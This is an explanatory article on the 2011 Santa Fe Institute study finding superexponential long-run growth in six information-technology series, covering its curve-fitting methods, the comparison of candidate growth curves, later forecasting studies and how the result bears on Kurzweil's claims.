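# Superexponential growth in information technology: the 2011 finding of Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and Gonzales

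## What did the study measure, and what was believed before it?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) found in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over the long run. They examined six long data series on how well people could store, send and process information, and rejected constant exponential growth in all six. They could not tell which faster-than-exponential curve was correct.

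Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales worked at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. They took all their data from a 2006 study by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who had drawn straight lines through the same six series and concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential. The two teams accept the same data but disagree about the shape of the curve that fits them.

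### Three kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time (the time it takes to double at its current rate of growth) stays the same, as it does for money earning a fixed rate of compound interest. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line. Something that doubles every fifty years is growing exponentially, even though people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, complain that popular books on technology use the word so loosely that readers come to believe every information technology grows exponentially all the time.

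Growth is superexponential when the doubling time shrinks, so that the line on the logarithmic scale bends upward. Hyperbolic growth is the special case in which the doubling time falls linearly to zero at a definite date. At that date the formula gives an infinite value, called a finite-time singularity. Nagy and colleagues distinguish this property of the formula from the "technological singularity" that writers on machine intelligence describe. Double exponential growth is also superexponential, but it has no such date, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially and the doubling time keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

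The table shows a hypothetical quantity that starts at 1 with an initial doubling time of ten years. The doubling time halves every forty years in the double exponential column and falls by one year per decade in the hyperbolic column.

| Year | Exponential: doubling time (value) | Double exponential: doubling time (value) | Hyperbolic: doubling time (value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years (1) | 10 years (1) | 10 years (1) |
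| 40 | 10 years (16) | 5 years (55) | 6 years (35) |
| 80 | 10 years (256) | 2.5 years (about 160,000) | 2 years (about 70,000) |
| 100 | 10 years (1,024) | 1.8 years (about 120 million) | 0 (infinite) |

By year 80, both of the faster curves are far above the exponential but within a factor of about two and a half of each other. By year 100, one has reached 120 million and the other has no finite value. With scattered historical data, it is therefore much easier to show that growth was faster than exponential than to tell which faster curve it followed.

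### Moore's law and its relatives

The popular belief in exponential progress goes back to Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel. In 1965 Moore claimed that the number of transistors per unit area of a chip doubles every year. In 1975 he slowed his estimate to a doubling every two years. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), he based the original claim on only a handful of data points, plotted on a logarithmic scale.

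Moore's claim concerned components on chips. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that people have since lumped three different things under the name: the number of components, the speed of computers, and the rate at which people adopt new technologies. Other measures acquired laws of their own. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) lists several:

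- Kryder's law: the density of data on magnetic disks doubles every year.
- Nielsen's law: the connection speed of high-end home users grows by 50% a year, which means a doubling every 21 months.
- Butter's law: the amount of data coming out of an optical fibre doubles every nine months.

The rates differ a good deal, but each law has a constant doubling time. The same paper offers a reason to expect this. Engineers improve a system in steps and set the target for each step as a percentage gain over what they already have. These gains compound, but the growth is exponential only if the steps come at even intervals. If each step takes less time than the one before, the same percentage gains produce superexponential growth.

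The usual view before the study was that information technology improved exponentially, though some observers suggested that progress was faster than that. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray applied a doubling time of 18 months to both storage and processing, and said that exponential growth had driven the information industry for a hundred years. He also said that progress "seems to be accelerating", which strictly speaking contradicts a constant doubling time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further in 2001 and proposed a double exponential. The investor Steve Jurvetson held the usual view in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). He wrote that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, rising rapidly and then levelling off, while a general capability such as computation, storage or bandwidth "tends to follow a pure exponential".

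### Measuring what a device does

That distinction between a device and a capability is central to Koh and Magee's 2006 study. They tracked information storage, using whichever device did it best at the time. A curve for magnetic tape alone would flatten as tape matured and engineers moved on to disks.

Koh and Magee worked from a classification by Magee and a colleague, Olivier de Weck. *A Functional Approach for Studying Technological Progress* (Amaya, 2008) describes the scheme as sorting technologies by what they act on (matter, energy or information) and what they do to it (transform, transport, store, exchange or control it). Koh and Magee took three of these functions for information: storage, transportation and transformation (computation). For each they defined what they called functional performance metrics. *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation* (Magee,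 2008) defines such a metric as an output divided by an input, for instance bits stored per dollar. This allows devices as different as a punch card and an optical disk to be compared on the same scale. Amaya acknowledges that the approach gives steadier long-run trends but is less informative about which particular device will lead next.

Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each metric. They found no lasting saturation and no jumps, even where one technology displaced another. Their 2008 sequel on energy technology, *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, reported annual rates of progress of 19–37% for information technology and 3–13% for energy. At those rates, information technology metrics double roughly every two to four years.

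At a Santa Fe Institute workshop in August 2008, Magee argued from this work that Moore had unknowingly extended a trend that was already about fifty years old, because computing as a function had improved by seven orders of magnitude (ten-million-fold) before 1965. This was his answer to the common suspicion that Moore's law fulfilled itself because chipmakers planned around it. Magee also reasoned that the trend should be exponential because people improve a technology by using the knowledge they have built up, so the gain in any period is proportional to the capability they start with.

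Earlier work had already suggested that a single growth rate did not fit every technology. In *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, Amaya and Magee (2008) applied the functional approach to radio and found that wireless throughput grew by about 5% a year from 1895 to 1979 and by about 51% a year after that, once engineers had introduced cellular networks. The doubling time fell from about thirteen years to about sixteen months. A single exponential explained 65% of the variation in the logarithm of throughput, while separate exponentials for the two periods explained 98% and 91%. Amaya and Magee interpreted this as one break between two periods of steady growth, and their two other wireless metrics looked like ordinary exponentials over the whole century.

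In the lecture *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development*, Magee (2010) put the growth of computing speed per dollar between 1965 and 2005 at about 50% a year. That is well above 37%, the top of the range that Koh and Magee had reported for any information technology over the full period. If growth in the last forty years of a series is well above the long-run average, growth in the earlier years must have been below it. A shrinking doubling time would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two figures may come from somewhat different fits.

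### The six series

Nagy and colleagues used two metrics for each function, one for performance and one for performance relative to cost. All dollar figures are adjusted for inflation to 2004 US dollars.

| Function | Metrics | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre; megabits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transportation (bandwidth) | Kilobits per second; kilobits per second per kilometre per dollar | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables |
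| Transformation (computation) | Million instructions per second (MIPS); MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

The six series cover different but overlapping periods, and five of them start in the nineteenth century. Of the data Amaya and Magee discuss in their 2008 paper, the bandwidth data go back furthest, starting about 150 years earlier, in the age of the telegraph. Their wired data points each come from either an undersea cable or the Internet backbone, the high-capacity links that join large networks. No series can run past 2006, when Koh and Magee published. Later data can therefore be used to test the fitted curves out of sample, meaning against data that played no part in the fitting.

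The oldest points require some interpretation, because nobody in the nineteenth century measured a telegraph in kilobits per second or a mechanical calculator in MIPS. For a thesis on wireless, Amaya had to choose a formula to convert early telegraph figures from words per minute to kilobits, and had only one source for the oldest equipment. The early points in Koh and Magee's series pose the same kind of problem. They are few but important, because a bend in a long curve depends heavily on where the curve begins.

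Before Koh and Magee assembled their computing series, the roboticist Hans Moravec had compiled performance figures for computers. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of such datasets, describes Moravec's as perhaps the oldest and best known. According to the same list, Koh and Magee expanded on Moravec's data, and so did the economist William Nordhaus, whose own study of computing found a break in the trend around the Second World War. Any agreement between Koh and Magee's series and Nordhaus's about the early decades may therefore partly reflect their shared use of Moravec's data.

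### Keeping only the records

Nagy and colleagues, like Koh and Magee, fitted their curves only to devices that outperformed every earlier device in the collection. For example, if six machines appear one after another with speeds of 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 9, the record series is 1, 3, 5, 9, and the machines with speeds of 2 and 4 drop out. The series traces the limit of what was technically possible, like a list of world records in athletics.

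Nagy and colleagues chose to track record-setting devices partly because the data have so many gaps. Many years have no observations, and for others the sources describe only a few devices. An average over the known devices would depend on which ordinary machines someone happened to write down. A series of records requires only the best device of its time, which people are also most likely to have documented. The series can still miss an undocumented record holder, and selecting records introduces its own biases, but it is clear what the series is supposed to measure.

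In Amaya's wireless data, using only records mostly reduced scatter and barely changed the growth rate. For spectral efficiency (the data rate per unit of radio spectrum), the growth rate was 14.4% a year with all systems included and 15.5% with records only. For coverage density (the data rate per unit of area), it went from 32% to 33%, while the share of variation that the exponential explained rose from 78% to 90%. Researchers still use the rule. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) defines long-term improvement by record-breaking points, and cites Koh and Magee among the evidence that such improvement is exponential.

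In a series of records, a single figure that is too high counts as a false record and excludes any later genuine record below it. Nagy and colleagues found one faulty entry in Koh and Magee's tables, for a 2001 supercomputer called the AlphaServer SC ES45, and left it out. Magee confirmed in 2009 that the data were wrong.

They put the remaining numbers online in the Performance Curve Database, a Santa Fe Institute website where anyone could download or plot the series. Muehlhauser and Rieber later used it for the prices of memory chips and hard drives, and added newer processors to Koh and Magee's series on computing speed per dollar.

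## How did the authors test for exponential growth, and what did they find?

Koh and Magee had put a straight line through each of the six record series, using an ordinary linear regression of the logarithm of performance on time:

ln y(t) = α + βt + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the metric in year t, ln is the natural logarithm, α sets the height of the line, β is its slope, which is the growth rate, and ε(t) is the error, the distance between the line and the data point. A quantity growing at rate β doubles every ln 2/β years (ln 2 is about 0.693), so a slope of 0.35 means a constant doubling time of about two years.

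On its own, the slope from such a regression cannot reveal superexponential growth, because the method returns the best-fitting constant rate whatever the data look like. Any sign of trouble is in the residuals, the errors left over after the fit. Nagy and colleagues spelled out four assumptions behind the regression and checked the residuals against them:

- Linearity: the trend in ln y is a straight line.
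- Independence: the error at one date tells you nothing about the error at another.
- Equal variance: the scatter around the trend is the same throughout.
- Normality: the errors follow a bell curve.

The assumptions of linearity and independence both failed, probably for related reasons. A straight line through data that bend upward is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which produces long runs of errors with the same sign. A contributor to the online discussion *does economic history point toward a singularity* says that standard errors and p-values usually assume independent errors, and that most wrong curves violate this assumption. The contributor's example is an S-curve that goes flat after 1950 while the real population keeps climbing.

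But errors can be correlated even when the curve is right. A technology that is well ahead of its trend in 1950 will probably still be ahead in 1952, especially in a series of records, which never goes down. Nagy and colleagues therefore replaced both assumptions and kept the other two.

### A curve that can bend

For the trend they borrowed a family of transformations that the statisticians George Box and David Cox published in 1964. It turns y into (y^λ − 1)/λ, or into ln y when the shape parameter λ is zero. The two cases join up smoothly, because the first expression approaches ln y as λ approaches zero. Statisticians normally use the family to find a scale on which the data form a straight line, and then do all their work on that scale. Nagy and colleagues preferred to keep the logarithmic scale and let the curve bend, so they set the transformed y equal to α + βt and solved for y:

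y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

When λ is 0, this becomes the exponential e^(α + βt). When λ is 1, y grows in a straight line, which is much slower. When λ is −1, y is the hyperbola 1/(1 − α − βt), and other negative values of λ give stretched versions of it. Koh and Magee's line is the case where λ is 0, so testing whether growth was exponential means testing whether λ is 0.

Differentiating the formula gives another way to think about λ:

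dy/dt = β · y^(1 − λ)

Magee had argued that engineers improve a technology in proportion to the capability they already have, which is this equation with λ = 0. With λ = −0.1, improvement is proportional to y^1.1. This feedback is only slightly stronger, but it means the formula's value becomes infinite at a finite date.

Nagy and colleagues assumed that the correlation between the errors of two observations decays with the time between them, as exp(−|t − t′|/ρ), where ρ is a decay time in years that they estimated from the data. If ρ were five years, for example, the correlation would be 0.82 for observations one year apart, 0.37 for those five years apart, and 0.02 for those twenty years apart. They also tried linear, spherical and rational quadratic decay, but exponential decay fitted best. They fitted each of the six series separately.

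Allowing for correlated errors makes the test more demanding. Errors that drift slowly can make an exponential trend appear to bend for decades, so the data have to bend more sharply before one can rule out a constant growth rate. The equal-variance assumption is less cautious because it means treating a nineteenth-century figure reconstructed from scanty records as no noisier than a measurement from 2000.

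### From the shape parameter to a doubling time

The growth rate at time t is the slope of ln y, which for this family is β/(1 + λ(α + βt)). At that rate, doubling takes

ln 2 · (1 + λ(α + βt))/β

years. Time enters this expression only through the term λβt, and dividing by β leaves λt. So the doubling time changes by λ ln 2 each year, and a plot of doubling time against date is a straight line. If λ is positive, doubling takes longer and longer. If λ is negative, the line slopes down and hits zero when 1 + λ(α + βt) = 0, that is, in the year

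t = −(α + 1/λ)/β

This is the finite-time singularity. Changing the units, for example from kilobits to megabits, changes α and β but not λ, the doubling times or the singularity date.

In an invented example, λ = −0.1 and the doubling time in 2000 is two years. The doubling time shrinks by 0.0693 years (about 25 days) each year. It is 8.9 years in 1900, 5.5 years in 1950 and 1.3 years in 2010, and it reaches zero around 2029. Performance rises about 70-fold from 2000 to 2010 and about 135,000-fold from 2000 to 2020. With a constant two-year doubling time, it would rise 32-fold and 1,024-fold over the same periods.

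Suppose the data only narrow λ to between −0.05 and −0.15, with the same two-year doubling time in 2000. That range excludes zero, so you could reject exponential growth with some confidence. But the date of the singularity would still be very uncertain, because λ is in the denominator of the formula for it. The singularity would come in 2019 if λ were −0.15 and in 2058 if λ were −0.05. A λ closer to zero could delay it by centuries.

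### Faster than exponential in all six series

Nagy and colleagues' estimates of λ were negative in all six series, and each differed from zero by a statistically significant amount.

They also converted the fits into doubling times for 1900, 1950 and 2000, which shrank from each date to the next. All three doubling times for a series are read from one fitted straight line, not measured separately in those years. The formula forces the drop between 1900 and 1950 to equal the drop between 1950 and 2000, so these figures would not show it if most of the real acceleration had happened within a single decade.

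Each fit also implied a singularity date with a standard error. Nagy and colleagues judged the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing", though they thought more data might eventually narrow them.

They also did not expect anything to become infinite. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argue that people dismiss hyperbolic curves for a bad reason, namely that infinite progress is absurd. In their view, the date is the latest point at which the formula can apply, so another pattern of growth must take over before then.

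Their example is a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who found that a hyperbola fitted the history of world population very well and put its singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Falling fertility was breaking that trend long before then. The hyperbola described the past well and correctly implied that the pattern could not continue, but it was useless for predicting what would happen instead.

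### Four curves through the same points

A negative λ rules out the exponential in favour of an accelerating curve, but it does not show that the power curve (the Box-Cox formula above) is the right one. Nagy and colleagues compared the power curve with two alternatives and with the plain exponential, using the same model of correlated errors for all four.

| Curve | Fitted trend in ln y | Doubling time | Parameters |
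|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | α + βt | Constant | 4 |
| Power curve | (1/λ) · ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) | Changes by λ ln 2 each year | 5 |
| Double exponential | ζ + exp(η + θt) | Shrinks by a fixed percentage each year | 5 |
| Piecewise exponential | α + βt, plus γ(t − τ) after year τ | Constant, then a different constant after year τ | 6 |

The parameter counts include two for the errors, their variance and the decay time ρ.

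The piecewise exponential has a slope of β up to the break date τ and β + γ afterwards, and the two lines must meet at τ. Amaya and Magee had already described progress in wireless this way, and Nordhaus had done the same for computers in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. Gray's *What Next?* describes computing price-performance in three pieces, doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that.

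Gray's first two periods overlap by five years, which suggests that dividing a trend into periods takes a lot of judgment. Jurvetson had warned Nagy and colleagues that one can support almost any story by choosing the right segments. In response, they used the fitting procedure to set the break date and allowed only one break.

Kurzweil proposed the double exponential. In Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE*, he says that the price-performance of computing took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle, and less than one year by the time of writing. But these figures look more hyperbolic than double exponential, though they are far too round to settle the question. In a double exponential, the doubling time shrinks by the same proportion each half-century, so a fall from three years to two should be followed by a fall to about 1.3. In hyperbolic growth,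 the doubling time falls in a straight line, which would bring it to one year.

None of the four curves levels off. Magee had a reason to leave out the S-shaped logistic curve, which does level off, at least for chips. A logistic curve fitted to Moore's original data levels off below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 the actual number was around a billion.

### Scoring the curves

Nagy and colleagues could not simply pick the curve that passed closest to the points, because a formula with more parameters can nearly always get closer. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each parameter:

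BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, and a lower BIC is better. For a series of 20 records, each parameter adds ln 20, or about 3 points, to the BIC, so an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it makes the data more than about 4.5 times as probable. The Akaike information criterion, an older measure, adds 2 points per parameter whatever the length of the series. It gave similar results, and Nagy and colleagues preferred the BIC because it is stricter.

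The piecewise exponential scored better than the power curve in every series except bandwidth in kilobits per second, five of the six, despite the penalty for its one extra parameter. The double exponential scored worse than the power curve in four of the six. Those two curves have the same number of parameters, so their scores differ only because of how well they fit the data.

Nagy and colleagues found the BIC gaps between the three accelerating curves much too small for any definite conclusion, so the scores don't establish a ranking. A gap of 2 points corresponds roughly to odds of less than three to one between two curves that seemed equally plausible beforehand. The BIC may also penalize the piecewise curve too lightly, because it counts the break date as an ordinary parameter even though the fitting procedure can move it to whichever year best suits the data. The fitted curves nearly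 coincide over the historical period and diverge dramatically only when extended a few decades into the future.

### Testing for a break that may not exist

Nagy and colleagues also compared the plain exponential with the piecewise one using a likelihood-ratio test. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log likelihoods, and the test calculates how likely a value at least that large would be if growth had been exponential. In the textbook case, the statistic then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. The piecewise curve has two extra parameters, γ and τ, so the textbook threshold for significance at the 5% level is 5.99. Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential in all six series.

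This differs from the textbook case because, if growth was exponential, γ is zero and the break date τ drops out of the formula. There is then no true τ to estimate, but the fitting procedure will still return the year in which random fluctuations look most like a bend.

*Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) explains that the usual test statistics follow a chi-squared distribution when the researcher fixes the break date in advance and the data can identify all the parameters. When the date is unknown, the researcher has to take the largest value of the statistic across all possible dates. *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm* (2024) calls working out the distribution of that maximum "extremely challenging", and *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) traces attempts to do so back to the 1960s.

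Describing "no break" as a break at the very end of the series, so that the date is always defined, does not necessarily help. *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (2026) shows that its general formula for the distribution of the test statistic fails under that description.

One practical remedy, noted in *A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter* (2015), is to keep candidate break dates away from the two ends of the series, which stops the maximum from growing without limit. Another is a test devised by the statistician Robert Davies, which adjusts the p-value according to how much the test statistic varies across the candidate break points. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) used this test on a very similar problem, looking for a change of slope in the relation between the pulsation period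 of certain stars and their brightness.

For the six technology series, counting τ as a full second parameter makes some allowance for the search, but it may not be the right amount, so the p-values for the piecewise curve are approximate. A good way to check them would be to simulate thousands of series with constant growth and correlated errors, fit both curves to each, and count how often the piecewise curve fits better by at least as much as it did in the real data.

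The test based on λ does not have this problem, because α and β keep their ordinary meaning when λ is zero, and λ could have come out either positive or negative. The power curve therefore gives the safer case against exponential growth, even though the piecewise curve had the better BIC in most of the series.

### A possible reason for the power curve

So far the power curve is only a convenient shape. In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive it from assumptions about how innovations happen.

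They start with unit cost, defined as 1/y. For storage per dollar, this is dollars per megabit, and for storage per cubic centimetre, it is the space a megabit takes up. They treat the date of an innovation as random and write F(t) for the probability that it has arrived by time t. They assume that cost depends on time only through F(t), never goes negative, and falls as F(t) rises. They also assume that the costs of independent technologies add up.

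Together these assumptions imply that unit cost must be −ln F(t), up to a constant factor. The probability that two independent innovations have both arrived is the product of their separate probabilities, while their costs are assumed to add, and the logarithm turns products into sums. If two technologies have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their costs are 0.69 and 0.92. The probability of having both is 0.2, which gives a cost of 1.61, the sum of the two costs. Claude Shannon used the same reasoning in 1948 to define information, and Nagy and colleagues interpret cost similarly, as the surprise of seeing an innovation so early.

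The remaining step concerns F(t) itself. Suppose an innovation needs many separate things to be in place, and arrives when the last of them does. Its date is then the maximum of many random dates. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, says that such a maximum usually follows one of three types of distribution, which a single formula covers:

F(t) = exp(−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ))

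Taking −1/ln F(t) gives y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), the curve they had fitted. A λ of zero corresponds to the Gumbel distribution and exponential growth. A positive λ corresponds to the Fréchet distribution and slower than exponential growth, and a negative λ to the reversed Weibull distribution and hyperbolic growth.

The elegant derivation depends almost entirely on two assumptions. One is that the cost of a megabit equals the logarithm of a probability. Nothing in economics or engineering requires this, and without it the extreme-value theory has no bearing on performance.

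The other concerns the dates at which the separate requirements are met. A reversed Weibull distribution arises only if those dates have an upper limit, a fixed year by which every requirement is certain to be met. That year is the singularity. If the dates are spread evenly up to the limit, the model gives the simple hyperbola with λ = −1. If they follow an ordinary bell curve, which has no upper limit, it gives plain exponential growth. The appendix offers a reason why progress might follow some member of the power family, but the negative sign of λ comes entirely from the data.

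## How strong is the result, and does it support Kurzweil?

The negative sign of λ comes from the data, not from theory, so the case for acceleration rests entirely on the six series. These form three overlapping pairs, for computing, storage and bandwidth. Computing speed and computing speed per dollar, for example, both depend on how fast the machines were. There are therefore at most three separate bodies of evidence. If λ were equally likely to come out positive or negative by chance, six independent series would all come out negative once in 64 tries, while three would do so once in eight.

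Even the three functions are not entirely separate. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that hard drives and transistors rely on different physics but are linked because computers need mass storage. Still, the result does not depend on the number of series, because Nagy and colleagues rejected constant growth in each one separately. The two series in each pair also overlap only partly, since the fastest computer of its day need not be the one with the best speed per dollar.

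A series of records can curve for reasons unrelated to technology. The best of a hundred known devices will usually beat the best of five, so if documentation improves partway through a series, the measured limit moves closer to the true one and growth appears to accelerate. A false early record hides the genuine records that follow it, which flattens the start of the curve. Both errors push λ in the negative direction.

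They are probably too small to matter much for computing. Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, including ordinary machines. When he compared the median device of each period instead of the best one, he still found that computing improved far faster after the 1940s than before. His sources for the earliest machines disagreed by as much as a factor of three. But an error of that size, spread over the 95 years from 1850 to 1945, changes the annual growth rate by only about 1.2 percentage points, while the growth rate rose by more than 40 points.

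### One jump or steady acceleration?

Nordhaus's data also raise a more serious problem. If growth in computing sped up only once, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators, a smooth curve fitted across both periods would still show the doubling time shrinking steadily for a century.

Before the Second World War, according to Nordhaus, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person calculating by hand. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user won four of five contests against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. Nordhaus found that the most likely break in the trend was in 1944, though neighbouring years fitted his data almost as well. He estimated separate rates of progress for the years before 1945 and for each later decade.

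| Period | Annual fall in the cost of computing power | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | About 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

These are logarithmic rates, and the first is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Nordhaus compared typical devices from different periods and put the early gains at around 3% a year, which implies a doubling time of about 23 years. On either estimate, the change in the 1940s was very large.

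After that, the doubling time got longer for four decades, then fell below one year. The speed-ups that began in 1945 and 1985 are both highly significant, but Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown between them. A single break misses the second speed-up and a smooth accelerating curve misses the slowdown, so neither describes his data very well.

Nordhaus rated machines from before about 1944 by how fast they could add, and later ones by broader benchmarks, so the jump in the 1940s might come from the change in measurement. To check, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The timings implied that it was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion in his chained index. Splicing the measures together therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the long-run total.

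Nagy and colleagues accepted that abrupt shifts might have happened, and their piecewise curve scored slightly better than the smooth one in most series. But they declined to follow Nordhaus in interpreting break dates as technological revolutions. They also expected the piecewise curve to predict badly, because a trend that had changed once could change again.

That is a good reason not to forecast with the piecewise curve, but a model that is useless for prediction can still describe the past correctly. For computing, Nordhaus's wartime break seems to describe the 1940s better than gradual acceleration does.

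A break in computing cannot directly explain why storage and bandwidth accelerated, though both had transitions of their own. Storage moved from punch cards to magnetic tape, and bandwidth from single cables to coaxial and then optical ones. Refitting the power curve to only the data after 1945 would be a useful check. If λ stayed clearly negative, the shift from mechanical to electronic machines could not be the whole explanation.

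### Later tests on other technologies

Nagy and colleagues conceded that their curves only summarise the past and might not predict the future. They judged each curve on the same data they had used to fit it (an in-sample fit), and they called such fits unreliable even with a penalty for extra parameters.

Three of the four later ran out-of-sample tests with Quan Bui in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013). They collected 10 to 39 years of annual costs and production for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy, computer hardware and beer. They fitted a formula to the data up to a given past year, then compared its predictions for later years with what happened. Repeating this for every possible pair of years gave them 37,745 forecast errors.

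They tried six formulas. In a generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other four used annual production, a one-year lag, or combinations of these variables.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially, and when it does, both laws predict an exponential fall in cost. Nordhaus's formula, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it. The curves from 2011 could also fit the past well and forecast badly.

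The team concluded that information technologies are "not special" in the shape of their curve and merely improve faster than most. This only appears to contradict the 2011 result, because none of the six formulas makes progress speed up just because time passes, so neither the power curve nor the double exponential was among the candidates. In the 2013 paper, Nagy and colleagues also cited their earlier finding and suggested that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over short spans.

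*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014; published in a journal in 2016) examined 28 technological domains. In all 28, a straight line fitted the logarithm of performance against time well. With patents instead of time as the explanatory variable, fewer than half the domains had fits that good.

A good straight-line fit is only weak evidence against acceleration, though. In the invented example from earlier, with λ = −0.1, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1970 to two in 2000, yet a straight line still explains about 99% of the variation in the logarithm over that period.

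Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Most of their data series were short, often 15 or 20 points. Only four of the 53 were computer or electronic hardware (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes), and the longest of those four covered 38 years. Like the other two studies, this one could easily have missed a bend that becomes visible only over a century.

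In a footnote, Farmer and Lafond accept the evidence from Nordhaus and the 2011 study that computers improved superexponentially over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of about 50 years or less. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) therefore go too far when they cite Farmer and Lafond's work as rigorous proof that long-term trends are random walks around an exponential, at least if "long-term" means the century or more covered by the 2011 study.

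One of Farmer and Lafond's results is some evidence against acceleration. At forecast horizons of more than about eleven years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, whereas accelerating progress should have been faster. But they had much less data at those horizons, and most of their technologies were chemicals.

Wright's law might reconcile the short exponentials with a long acceleration. If production grows faster and faster, the law predicts that costs will fall faster and faster too, with no need for a hyperbola in time. But Nordhaus's figures for early calculators don't fit this idea very well. Cumulative production rose from about 8,200 machines in 1900 to 910,000 in 1920, but computing power from the typical device of 1900–1939 cost only about a third less than in the late nineteenth century. The change in the 1940s probably involved more than the scale of production.

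### What a random walk does to the evidence

Farmer and Lafond's model also raises a statistical problem for the 2011 result. In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of cost each year equals last year's value plus an average change plus a random shock:

ln p(t) = ln p(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here p is the cost, μ is the average annual change (negative if the technology is improving) and n(t) is the shock. The shocks never fade, so a lucky breakthrough leaves the technology permanently ahead of where it would have been. In the 2011 model, by contrast, a technology that gets ahead of its trend gradually drifts back.

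To test the random walk, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead, each with μ estimated from six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicted, provided that it included a positive correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. Their series were too short for the standard test of whether shocks are permanent, but forecasts that assumed permanent shocks beat several alternatives.

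If shocks are permanent, a technology with a constant average growth rate can by chance follow a curve that looks like acceleration. Nagy and colleagues partly allowed for this in 2011, because errors with a very long decay time behave almost like a random walk. But they estimated the decay time and the curve together, and a flexible curve can fit some of the random movement that should be attributed to the errors.

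Nordhaus's data show roughly how much of the evidence still holds. Computing power per dollar grew at about 3% a year before 1945, 37% a year from 1945 to 1980, and 64% a year after that. Farmer and Lafond found larger shocks in technologies that improve faster. For a technology that improves at 50% a year, their fitted relation gives annual shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.4 on the natural-log scale.

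With shocks of that size, and with the correlation between years that Farmer and Lafond estimated, the increase in growth after 1945 is about five standard errors, which is very hard to attribute to chance. The further increase after 1980 is slightly less than two standard errors, and even that overstates the evidence, because Nordhaus could see the data before choosing 1980 as the dividing line. So under a random walk, the evidence for the wartime jump is still strong, but it is doubtful that computing has kept accelerating since.

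### What Kurzweil claimed

Kurzweil proposed his double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a published exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, he makes the same claim for technology in general. He lists computation, communication, brain scanning, miniaturization and biotechnology, and says the data show "(at least) double exponential growth".

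Elsewhere Kurzweil describes ordinary exponential growth. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he claims exponential growth for "every aspect of information and information technology". In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he says that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies "follow amazingly precise exponential trajectories". Taken literally, these statements conflict with the double exponential, and the 2011 result counts against them. That result fits much better with what he wrote in 2001.

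Kurzweil's loose use of the word also caused trouble in a dispute with the researcher Ilkka Tuomi. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi argued that people had stretched Moore's law far beyond Moore's assumptions, and he questioned whether trends in computing were really exponential. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used had never existed: a quarter-MIPS machine at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars, and a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology was growing linearly.

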